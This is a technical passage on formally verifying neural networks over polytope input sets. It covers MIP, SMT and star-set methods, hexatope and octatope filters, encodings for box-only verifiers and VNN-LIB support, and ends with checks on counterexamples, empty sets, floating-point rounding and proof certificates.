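| −100 to 100 | A guess | −49.65 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | The square | −0.15 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | The triangle | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the bounds from the triangle prove the claim before the solver branches on δ. Bounds that are too tight are worse than loose ones. With u = 0.3, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ 0.3δ would exclude every input with x₁ + x₂ > 0.8, and the solver would report a minimum of 0.3.

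α,β-CROWN has a MIP option for smaller networks, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as combining the encoding with tight intermediate bounds from linear relaxation. The limit on size comes from the number of unstable neurons, since each one adds a variable like δ.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver handles the two cases of a ReLU as a logical "or" and looks for a violation directly. For the running example, it receives the inequalities of I, the equation for z, the condition 0.6 − y < 0, and

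(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

In the first case, y > 0.6 requires x₁ + x₂ > 1.1, which contradicts x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. In the second, it requires 0.6 < 0, which is false. Neither case has a solution, so the claim holds. This encoding is correct without l and u, but the bounds reduce the solver's work because it can drop one case for every neuron whose sign they determine.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu et al., 2024) describes a solver of this kind for neural networks. Its input query contains bounds on variables, linear equations and inequalities, and piecewise-linear constraints such as ReLUs. The query can therefore include a linear inequality between two network inputs directly.

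### Star sets

A reachability method pushes the whole input set through the network one layer at a time and compares the resulting outputs with O. For polytopes, a convenient representation is the star set

{c + Vα : Pα ≤ q},

where c is a vector, V a matrix, and α a vector of variables restricted by linear inequalities. The input polytope is a star set with c = 0, V the identity matrix, P = A and q = b, so α is the input itself.

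Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, list the operations that the method needs. Multiplying by a weight matrix W and adding a vector d changes c to Wc + d and V to WV, and leaves the inequalities alone. Intersecting the set with a half-space Hy ≤ h adds one inequality on α,

HVα ≤ h − Hc.

To apply a ReLU, the method finds the neuron's range over the star set by solving two LPs. If the neuron is unstable, the method splits the set at z = 0 with two half-space intersections. It leaves the part with z ≥ 0 unchanged and, in the other part, sets the neuron's entry of c and its row of V to zero.

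| Set in the running example | c | V | Inequalities on α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | (0, 0) | Identity | Triangle |
| z | −0.5 | (1, 1) | Triangle |
| ReLU(z), neuron on | −0.5 | (1, 1) | Triangle, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.5 |
| ReLU(z), neuron off | 0 | (0, 0) | Triangle, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5 |
| f, neuron on | 1.1 | (−1, −1) | Triangle, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.5 |
| f, neuron off | 0.6 | (0, 0) | Triangle, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5 |

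The two LPs for z give −0.5 and 0.5. A third LP gives a minimum of 0.1 for f where the neuron is on, and f is constant where the neuron is off. Every row includes the triangle's inequalities, so the method uses them for hidden neurons and the output without a separate step.

The variables α remain the original inputs throughout. If part of the output set violates the claim, the values of α that produce that part are the inputs responsible, and the tool NNV can construct the complete set of these inputs. This link between inputs and outputs is especially useful in control problems, where a network acts at every time step. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues note in *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks* that over-approximating a network's range loses the link and becomes too imprecise over many control cycles.

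An exact analysis can produce up to 2ⁿ sets for n ReLUs. The method can avoid splitting by adding a variable y for each unstable neuron's output and constraining it with y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the ReLU's upper line, which gives an over-approximation. NNV's *Quick Start* lists the two versions as "exact-star" and "approx-star". The approximate version is enough in the running example because the bounds on z come from the triangle.

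### Hexatopes and octatopes

After other optimisations, solving the LPs that find the neurons' ranges takes most of the time in exact star-set analysis. Bak and colleagues therefore studied star sets with simpler inequalities. A hexatope allows only inequalities of the form αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b, and an octatope allows ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b. In two dimensions, the set of allowed α has at most six sides for a hexatope and eight for an octatope, hence the names. A zonotope is simpler still. Its α range over a box, so the box formula gives the minimum of any linear function.

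When every inequality has the form αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b, the dual problem is a minimum-cost flow problem. Each variable is a node, each inequality is an edge with cost b per unit of flow, and the flow must meet the demand at every node at the lowest total cost. This problem has strongly polynomial algorithms, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on the numbers of variables and inequalities but not on the size of the coefficients. No such algorithm is known for general LPs.

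An octatope can be converted to a hexatope by replacing each αᵢ with (αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻)/2. The inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ b, for example, becomes α₁⁺ − α₂⁻ ≤ b and α₂⁺ − α₁⁻ ≤ b. The two families therefore contain the same sets if the hexatope may have twice as many variables. (Bak and colleagues call hexatopes less expressive, which is true only for a fixed number of variables.)

Many of the input polytopes in earlier sections fit these forms exactly. Order relations and limits on the difference between two sensors are already difference constraints. The diagonal sides of the spacecraft octagons have the form ±v₁ ± v₂ ≤ 4.31, so each octagon is an octatope. A simplex is a hexatope in any dimension, because the running totals of its coordinates satisfy 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ … ≤ yd ≤ 1. For the triangle, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂, and the linear map back to the inputs is x = (y₁, y₂ − y₁).

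After the first ReLU split, the set is usually no longer a hexatope or octatope, because the boundary z = 0 has arbitrary coefficients. The method then has to enclose the set in a new hexatope or octatope. Finding the tightest one requires solving an LP for every allowed inequality, and the number of LPs grows quadratically with the number of variables.

For this reason, Bak and colleagues use these sets as a filter. Their program keeps both an exact star set and a looser set. If the looser set shows that a neuron is always on or always off, the program skips the LPs over the star set. They tested the filter on seven ACAS Xu property-network combinations and counted LPs instead of measuring time. The table adds up their counts.

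| Looser set | LPs for neuron bounds | LPs to tighten the set after splits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 465,938 | 0 | 465,938 |
| Zonotope, never tightened | 65,431 | 0 | 65,431 |
| Zonotope, tightened | 23,574 | 83,968 | 107,542 |
| Hexatope, tightened | 19,389 | 252,063 | 271,452 |
| Octatope, tightened | 18,907 | 756,186 | 775,093 |

Even a perfect filter would leave 13,271 LPs for bounding the neurons that really are unstable. The octatope removed about half of the unnecessary LPs that the tightened zonotope left. But tightening the octatope took more LPs than the entire method uses without a filter, and the untightened zonotope needed the fewest LPs in total.

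Part of that excess looks avoidable. The counts fit about 10, 30 and 90 LPs per tightening for the three kinds of set, but the five variables of ACAS Xu give only 50 distinct octatope inequalities. The doubled variables list each two-variable inequality twice, so the program seems to have solved those LPs twice. Removing the duplicates would reduce the 756,186 LPs to about 420,000, still far more than the zonotope needs.

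The flow algorithm did not save time either. In one case, Gurobi took 0.17 milliseconds per problem on average, while a Python implementation of the flow method took about 1.9 milliseconds and failed on 0.65% of the problems. Bak and colleagues conclude that both the tightening step and the flow software must improve before octatopes can speed up the whole analysis. The tests also don't measure what octatopes gain on an input set with oblique sides, because the ACAS Xu properties tested bound each input separately.

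### Changing the variables

For some polytopes, a user can keep an ordinary box verifier and change the network's inputs. A parallelotope is the image of a box under an invertible linear map followed by a shift, x = c + Mt, where t ranges over the box. In the plane it is a parallelogram. If the first layer of the network computes Wx + d, then

Wx + d = (WM)t + (Wc + d),

so the user only has to replace the first layer's weights and constants. The new network has the input t, its input set is exactly a box, and any counterexample t corresponds to the original input c + Mt.

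Take the rotated rectangle

0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1

as the input set for the network of the running example. Its corners are (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the original coordinates, its bounding box lets both inputs range from −0.5 to 1. The box includes (1, 1), where f is −0.9, so verification over the box fails.

Substituting s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂ turns the rectangle into the box 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, −1 ≤ t ≤ 1, with x₁ = (s + t)/2 and x₂ = (s − t)/2. The neuron's input becomes z = s − 0.5, and the box formula gives its exact range, −0.5 to 0.5. The linear bound 0.6 − 0.5s has a minimum of 0.1 on this box, which proves the claim for the whole rectangle without a split or an LP.

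This also proves the claim for the triangle, which lies inside the rectangle. The rectangle and the unit square both have area 1, so they include the same area outside the triangle. The rectangle works better than the square because it stops at x₁ + x₂ = 1, and f falls as x₁ + x₂ increases.

The sensor band |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.01 is a good candidate for the same treatment. Because the readings stay between 0 and 1, the band is a hexagon. The parallelogram 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −0.01 ≤ x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.01 encloses it and has only 0.5% more area. With five such pairs of sensors, the parallelograms would increase the input set's volume by only about 2.5%.

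No linear change of variables turns a box into a triangle, even with extra input variables. A box is symmetric about its centre, and linear maps preserve this symmetry, so the image of a box of any dimension, called a zonotope, is symmetric too. A triangle has no such symmetry. Reflection through a centre would have to pair up its vertices, and since there are three, at least one would map to itself. That vertex would be the centre, but a vertex is never halfway between two other points of the triangle.

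A regular octagon does have this symmetry, and it is the image of a box with four variables. For the spacecraft's velocity octagon,

v = t₁g₁ + t₂g₂ + t₃g₃ + t₄g₄, −1 ≤ tₖ ≤ 1,

where the vectors gₖ have length 1.263, half a side of the octagon, and point at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The box formula over t now gives the exact maximum of any linear function of the velocity. In a diagonal direction, it gives 3.049 instead of the 4.31 from the octagon's bounding box. The price is two more inputs, and splitting a tₖ produces pieces that can overlap in v. In three or more dimensions, symmetry about the centre is not enough, because the faces of a zonotope must be symmetric as well. The cross-polytope fails this test, since its faces are simplices.

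A layer with a ReLU can do what a linear layer can't. The sampling method described earlier sorts random numbers and uses the gaps between them as a point of the simplex. The same construction maps the unit square onto the triangle:

x₁ = min(t₁, t₂), x₂ = |t₁ − t₂|.

Both formulas need only r = ReLU(t₁ − t₂), because min(t₁, t₂) = t₁ − r and |t₁ − t₂| = 2r − t₁ + t₂. Putting this layer in front of the network gives an exact problem over a box, but the new ReLU is unstable and adds relaxation error. The first lower bound on f is −0.4. Splitting the new ReLU makes x₁ + x₂ equal to t₁ in one part and t₂ in the other, which raises the lower bound to 0.1 in both. Sorting more inputs takes more ReLUs, so this encoding is mainly useful with a complete box verifier that doesn't support inequalities.

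### The inequalities as extra outputs

Another option works for every polytope and leaves the input coordinates alone. The user keeps the bounding box as the input set and makes the network output Ax − b alongside f(x). The verifier then searches the box for a point with

Ax − b ≤ 0 and f(x) < 0.

Such a point is a counterexample in I, and if none exists, the claim holds on I. The new outputs are linear in the input, so a direct connection can carry them to the last layer. If the tool accepts only plain layers, the network can pass xⱼ − Lⱼ through the hidden layers, where Lⱼ is the box's lower bound on input j. This value is never negative, so the ReLUs leave it unchanged and add no relaxation error.

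The triangle needs one extra output, g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1, because its other two inequalities are sides of the square. A violation requires g ≤ 0 and f < 0 at the same point. Over the square, g ranges from −1 to 1 and f from −0.9 to 0.6. Each condition can hold on its own, so a verifier that bounds the outputs separately can't rule out a violation at the root of the search, even with exact bounds. Separate bounds don't show that the minima occur at opposite corners, (0, 0) for g and (1, 1) for f.

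Splitting the ReLU doesn't resolve the problem. In the part where the neuron is on, f is exactly 1.1 − x₁ − x₂, but its minimum over the square is still −0.9. So the verifier has to solve one LP with both conditions, or combine the two outputs with a multiplier as in the earlier section on bounds.

If the verifier only halves the box, it can discard a part where g is always positive and accept a part where f is never negative. A part stays undecided if x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 at its lower left corner and greater than 1.1 at its upper right corner. With the same splitting rule as before, the proof ends with 75 boxes, compared with 23 for relaxed clipping and 3 for the LP. The encoding is exact, but a verifier that treats g as just another output can't use g to shrink boxes or tighten the neuron's range.

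### Merging the conditions into one output

A short network added after the outputs can combine the conditions. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) uses such a suffix to translate properties between verifiers. The framework takes a network and a property, rewrites both into a form the chosen verifier supports, and runs the verifier. Shriver et al. report that the framework raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

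One example is a classifier for pictures of clothing. The property is that whenever the network classifies an image as a coat, it scores "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker". The verifier MIPVerify can't express this because it handles only robustness, the claim that all inputs in a region receive the same label. DNNV adds a suffix to the network that labels each original output as a violation or a non-violation. Proving that no input receives the label "violation" is then a robustness problem, which MIPVerify can handle.

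The suffix in this reduction tests the output constraints. An oblique inequality between inputs is a different matter, since a suffix can only test values that reach it. Once the network also outputs Ax − b, however, the same idea applies to the inequalities of I. One possible suffix for the triangle computes

v(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(f(x)).

Both terms are nonnegative, so v(x) = 0 exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and f(x) ≤ 0. Proving v > 0 on the square therefore proves f > 0 on the triangle, with one output and a box as the input set. The minimum of v on the square is 0.1, so the claim about v is true. (A claim whose minimum on I is exactly 0 can't be proved this way, because the suffix counts f(x) = 0 as a violation.)

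The root bound is still inconclusive, since the best linear lower bound on v there has a minimum of 0. But once the verifier splits the original ReLU, the suffix succeeds where separate bounds failed. In the part where the neuron is on, the verifier can use lower lines with slope 1 for both ReLUs of the suffix:

v(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (1.1 − x₁ − x₂) = 0.1.

In the other part, f is 0.6, so v is at least 0.6. The slopes of the lower lines play the same role as multipliers, and a verifier that already optimises these slopes can find this proof without special code for polytopes. The proof needs one split instead of the 74 needed to produce the 75 boxes.

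### What formats and tools accept

VNN-LIB is the common format for stating verification properties, and ONNX is the corresponding format for networks. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so a solver that finds the description unsatisfiable has proved the claim. According to Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, an assertion can compare any two arithmetic expressions built from the network's inputs and outputs. For the running example, with two inputs and one output, the assertions are

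```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= (+ X[0] X[1]) 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.0))
```

The third line is the inequality that a box can't express. Version 1.0 had the same arithmetic operations and comparisons but used a different notation for variables. It had no formal syntax, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented incompatible variants.

A given verifier may not be able to handle every valid file. For example, the grammar also allows products of variables, which many tools don't support. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) announced named subsets of the language for different verifiers, called "logics", and a standard command that verifiers use to report their capabilities. A VNN-LIB solver database collects these reports and lets users search by the kind of arithmetic they need.

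NNV shows how the format and the tool can differ. NNV's *Set Types* documentation includes a constructor Star(V, C, d) for star sets with general linear constraints, where, as NNV's *Adding New Set Types* explains, the first column of V is the centre. The triangle is

```
Star([0 1 0; 0 0 1], [1 1; -1 0; 0 -1], [1; 0; 0])
```

and NNV can propagate it exactly. But the function that reads VNN-LIB files returns only a lower and an upper bound for each input, together with the output property, according to NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*. A user who wants NNV to use the oblique side should therefore build the star set directly.

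In Marabou, the user can add the inequality to the input query. In α,β-CROWN, clipping is the natural way to include it. Zhou and colleagues designed their clipping procedure to accept constraints from sources other than bound propagation, and Yarbrough and colleagues used it on polytopes. The algorithm can therefore use input inequalities, but the standard program may not read them from every VNN-LIB file.

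The annual competition has put little pressure on developers to support general polytope input sets, because a tool could compete without handling them. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 rules allowed conditions on both inputs and outputs to combine "and" and "or", but their example of a complex input set is several boxes. Teams also chose which benchmarks to enter. CORA ran on 9 and nnenum on 12, out of 16 in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. A benchmark entered the regular track only if at least half of the tool participants voted for it.

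For 2026, VNN-COMP again asked benchmark proposers for ONNX networks and VNN-LIB specifications, and its introductory session in January covered VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0. VNN-LIB can express a polytope input set, but the competition website lists no requirement that benchmarks include one.

The extra-output encoding fits the 2025 format even for tools that read only boxes, because the file contains interval bounds on the inputs and an "and" of conditions on the outputs. The running example can also test whether a tool supports inequalities. The claim is true on the triangle and false on the square, so a tool that returns (1, 1) as a counterexample has not applied the third assertion.

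## Checking a verdict: counterexamples, empty sets and rounding errors

A verifier can return a wrong verdict even if its method is correct, because the program rounds numbers and may contain bugs. The user may also have described the wrong polytope. Each of these errors has its own check.

### Checking a counterexample

The verdict "violated" is the easiest to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls a satisfying input an efficient proof, since anyone can run it through the network. If the output lies in O, the verifier has modelled the network incorrectly. The input must also satisfy every inequality of I. In the running example, the point (1, 1) fails this second test.

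The user should run the network on the software and hardware that will run it in practice. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five implementations of the same convolutional layers and found that their rounding errors differ. An output of −10⁻⁷ on one machine may be positive on another.

Solvers work with tolerances, so a reported point may violate an inequality by about 10⁻⁷. Accepting the point could refute a true claim, and rejecting it could discard a real counterexample just inside the boundary. It is better to move the point into I and run the network on it again. Suppose the point violates an inequality by δ, and some interior point of I satisfies the same inequality with slack t. Moving the reported point a fraction δ/(δ + t) of the way towards the interior point makes it satisfy the inequality. If it violates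 several inequalities, the largest of these fractions is enough.

Suppose the reported counterexample is (0.6, 0.4000001), which lies just outside the triangle because it breaks x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 by 10⁻⁷. The interior point (1/3, 1/3) has slack 1/3, so the reported point has to move only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the way towards it to enter the triangle. If the constant in f is 0.4, the output is about −0.1 before and after the move, and the counterexample is real. If the constant is 0.5, the output is −10⁻⁷ before the move but not negative after it, and the claim is true because the minimum of f on the triangle is 0. When the moved point no longer violates the claim, the verdict should go back to "unknown".

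Checking the inequalities can also introduce rounding errors. In double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, 0.1 + 0.9 gives exactly 1. But the stored versions of 0.1 and 0.9 are both slightly too large, and their true sum exceeds 1 by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Every stored number is a fraction, so a program can check the inequalities without rounding by using exact rational arithmetic.

### Proofs about an empty set

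If the verdict is "verified", the user should first check that the input set I contains at least one point. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) includes this condition in its definition of the problem. A complete verifier searches I for an input that breaks the claim, and it will never find one if I is empty.

One mistyped inequality sign can make the triangle empty. In the form Ax ≤ b, its inequalities are −x₁ ≤ 0, −x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. If someone types Ax ≥ b, all three reverse, and adding them gives 0 ≥ 1. No input satisfies all three, so a verifier can correctly but vacuously prove both f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x) ≥ 100.

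Clipping would hide the mistake. On the unit square, the first two reversed inequalities shrink the box to the point (0, 0), where the third has no solution. The method of Zhou and colleagues would then count the box as verified. Counting an empty box as verified is correct when it is one part of a larger search, but if the whole input set is empty, the program should report an error.

An interior point of I shows that I is not empty, and the LP for detecting flat sets also finds such a point. Another check is to give the verifier an impossible claim, such as 0 ≥ 1, over the same input set. It should return a counterexample. If it returns "verified", the set it worked with was empty. This check uses the same input file as the real claim, so it also catches inequalities that the tool misreads.

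Some sign errors leave the set nonempty but wrong. Reversing only x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 on the unit square leaves the opposite triangle, and the verifier would report (1, 1) as a counterexample. The user can catch such errors by testing a few points that are clearly inside or outside the intended set. Here, (0.2, 0.2) should satisfy every inequality, and (0.9, 0.9) should violate x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

### Proportions of a flat set

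A single point can't settle a claim about a proportion of the input set. Zhang and colleagues define the property (I, O, p) only for input sets with positive volume. If an equality such as x₁ + x₂ = 1 makes I flat, the proportion is 0/0. Their algorithm then accepts every p, and so does PREMAP when both of its volume estimates are zero. For example, if the constant in f is lowered to 0.4, every point on the triangle's slanted edge has the output −0.1, but the algorithm would still accept the claim that all of them are good.

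The user has to restate the problem with fewer inputs. On the slanted edge, x₂ = 1 − x₁, so x₁ is the only free input. The inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 become 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, which is a box in one dimension. If a neuron in the first layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + d, substitution gives

(w₁ − w₂)x₁ + (w₂ + d).

In the running example, the weights cancel, z is always 0.5, and f is 0.1 on the whole edge.

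Proportions are now measured by length instead of area. Suppose the network is f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the edge, x₁ − x₂ = 2x₁ − 1, so f is nonnegative when x₁ ≤ 0.8, and 80% of the inputs are good. Eliminating x₁ instead gives x₂ ≥ 0.2, which is also 80%. The choice of which variable to eliminate never affects the proportion, because the change of coordinates multiplies all lengths, or all volumes in higher dimensions, by the same factor.

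Elimination also helps with ordinary claims. If a program stores the equality as two inequalities, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, their right-hand sides must match exactly. If rounding makes the second larger by 10⁻¹⁶, the set is empty and every claim about it is true.

### Rounding the bounding box outward

If one of the inequalities is 3x₁ ≤ 1, the upper limit for x₁ is 1/3, but the nearest double-precision number is slightly smaller. A box with that limit misses a thin slice of I, so a proof over the box doesn't cover the slice. The program should therefore round lower limits down and upper limits up. This is called directed rounding, and processors support it directly.

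Rounding the final number is not enough if the solver has already made a larger error. A floating-point vertex comes from a system of equations and can be off by much more than the last digit. The multipliers of an LP have the same problem. As explained earlier, nonnegative multipliers y with Aᵀy = eⱼ prove that xⱼ ≤ bᵀy. A solver satisfies this equation only approximately and leaves a remainder r = eⱼ − Aᵀy, so that

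xⱼ = yᵀAx + rᵀx ≤ bᵀy + rᵀx.

Rough limits on the inputs are enough to bound the last term. For the triangle's upper limit on x₁, the exact multipliers are 1 for x₂ ≥ 0 and 1 for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. If the solver returns 0.999 for the second multiplier, bᵀy is 0.999, and a box with this limit would miss the corner (1, 0). The remainder is r = (0.001, 0.001). If the user knows that neither input exceeds 10, the last term is at most 0.02, and the corrected limit is 0.999 + 0.02 = 1.019. Repeating the correction with 1.019 as the limit on both inputs gives about 1.001.

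### Safe bounds from linear programs

The same precaution applies to the LPs that bound the network. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues warn in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds* that LP solvers sometimes miss the optimum without any sign of failure. This is dangerous for a lower bound, because a solver that stops early at a point of I reports a value above the true minimum. In the running example, the linear bound 0.6 − 0.75(x₁ + x₂) has a minimum of −0.15 on the triangle, but a solver that stops at (0.5, 0.4) would report −0.075. Much smaller errors can matter, since the robot arm discussed earlier has a piece with a margin of only 0.000053.

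A bound from the multipliers errs in the safe direction. With the multiplier β for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the dual bound derived earlier is the minimum over the square of

(β − 0.75)(x₁ + x₂) + 0.6 − β.

Suppose the solver returns β = 0.7 instead of the best value, 0.75. The function is then −0.05(x₁ + x₂) − 0.1, and its minimum over the square is −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. This bound is lower than the exact −0.15 but valid, as is the bound from any β ≥ 0.

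The only remaining source of error is the arithmetic. In double precision, 0.6 − 0.7 − 0.1 comes out as −0.19999999999999998, which is slightly too high. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) guards against this error with directed rounding and interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that certainly contains it. The LP solver can still use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. After it finishes, a short calculation sets any negative multipliers to zero, encloses the remaining coefficients in intervals, minimises over the box and rounds the result down.

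The method needs rigorous limits of reasonable size on every variable. In the example, the leftover term −0.05(x₁ + x₂) loosens the bound by 0.1 over the unit square, but it would loosen it by 100 if each input could reach 1,000. A bounding box rounded outward supplies these limits. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* instead corrects the multipliers until they satisfy the dual constraints exactly. In the example, this could mean changing β to 0.75, which makes the leftover term zero.

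Rounding can also make a verifier discard a box that it should keep. Take the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.3 and a box whose lower left corner is (0.1, 0.2). The corner satisfies the inequality, but a computer in double precision obtains 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30000000000000004 and concludes that the box does not intersect I. The program should round the sum down and the limit 0.3 up before comparing them. When several inequalities rule out a box only in combination, the program needs multipliers that prove the contradiction. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) notes that Neumaier and Shcherbina's method also provides safe certificates of this kind.

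### Documented errors

Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can invalidate a complete verifier's results on ordinary trained networks. They took 32 images from each of two datasets, all of which the verifier MIPVerify had proved robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then used MIPVerify to find the input in the permitted box that came closest to changing the label. Random changes to that input of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, always within the box, were often enough to change the label. Across five implementations of the networks, they found counterexamples to MIPVerify's robustness verdicts in 82 of 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from an implementation that uses a fast but less accurate convolution method.

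Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of robustness, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for typical problems. Looser bounds also happened to prevent some false proofs. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear relaxation, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. However, they then built a network for which CROWN's proof was also wrong.

Jia and Rinard reject the approach of verifying a slightly larger input set, say with ε = 0.1, and claiming robustness only for ε = 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the numerical error is smaller than the margin. Zombori and colleagues built a network where the error is at least as large as the margin. One neuron adds 1 to a large number ω and subtracts ω again. The result should be 1, but if ω is at least 2⁵⁴ and the computer adds 1 to ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which changes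 the behavior of the whole network.

Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, on 500 versions of the network with 17 values of ω each. All three solvers missed the counterexample every time. Weights that large look suspicious, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers. The disguised networks fooled all three solvers in at least 92% of cases for ω = 2⁵⁴ and in every case for larger values. Slightly perturbing the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

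Bugs can also cause false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while classifying most others robustly, so that standard attacks would not find the misclassified inputs. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Every claim in the SoundnessBench category of the 2025 competition was false, so a proof of any of them probably indicated a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The running example provides a similar test for polytopes. With the constant 0.4, its claim is false on the triangle, so a tool that returns "verified" is wrong.

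### What a proof certificate covers

Some verifiers return a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this feature to Marabou. The proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the ReLUs. Each leaf has a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction, like the sum 0 ≥ 1 above. The checker confirms that the splits cover all cases and that the multipliers at each leaf produce a contradiction.

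They tested it on 180 claims about the ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou proved 113 of the claims. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The checker accepted all but 77 of 1.46 million leaves, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed completely. The SMT solver cvc5 re-solved each of the 77 failed leaves in under 20 seconds and confirmed Marabou's result, so the errors were in the multipliers and did not affect the verdicts.

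That first checker used floating-point arithmetic itself. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover with exact arithmetic. They also proved the checker's central step, that valid multipliers imply the constraints have no solution. The new checker is slower, and they have proved only some properties of the remaining code.

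Both papers define a claim by lower and upper bounds on individual inputs and outputs, so their input sets are boxes. The proof format can also express a polytope, because it consists of linear equations and bounds on variables. For the triangle, the user adds a variable s with the equation x₁ + x₂ − s = 0 and the bound s ≤ 1, as in the extra-output encoding from the previous section. The proof of the running example then has two leaves, one for each case of the SMT encoding, and the bound s ≤ 1 rules out the case where the neuron is on. The mathematics of the proof stays the same, but neither paper tests such an inequality.

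A valid certificate does not rule out the other errors. In the experiments of Isac and colleagues, Marabou's preprocessing ran before proof production began, so an error there would go unnoticed. A checker would also accept the proof for the mistyped triangle, because the reversed inequalities are contradictory. The proof can still reveal this mistake, because if no leaf or intermediate step uses the output condition, the input constraints alone are contradictory and I is empty.

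The certificate also applies to the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds, so its output can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) gives 2⁵³ + 2. In slides from February, Continental (2026) announced FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, two verifiers that account for such differences, but had not yet published the work.

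A certificate for a claim about a proportion would also have to establish volumes. The kind of proof Marabou produces can show that a polytope contains only good inputs, but not how much of I the polytope fills. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that the newer solvers with probabilistic guarantees still lack proof certificates, and that checking them will require formal libraries for measure and probability theory.
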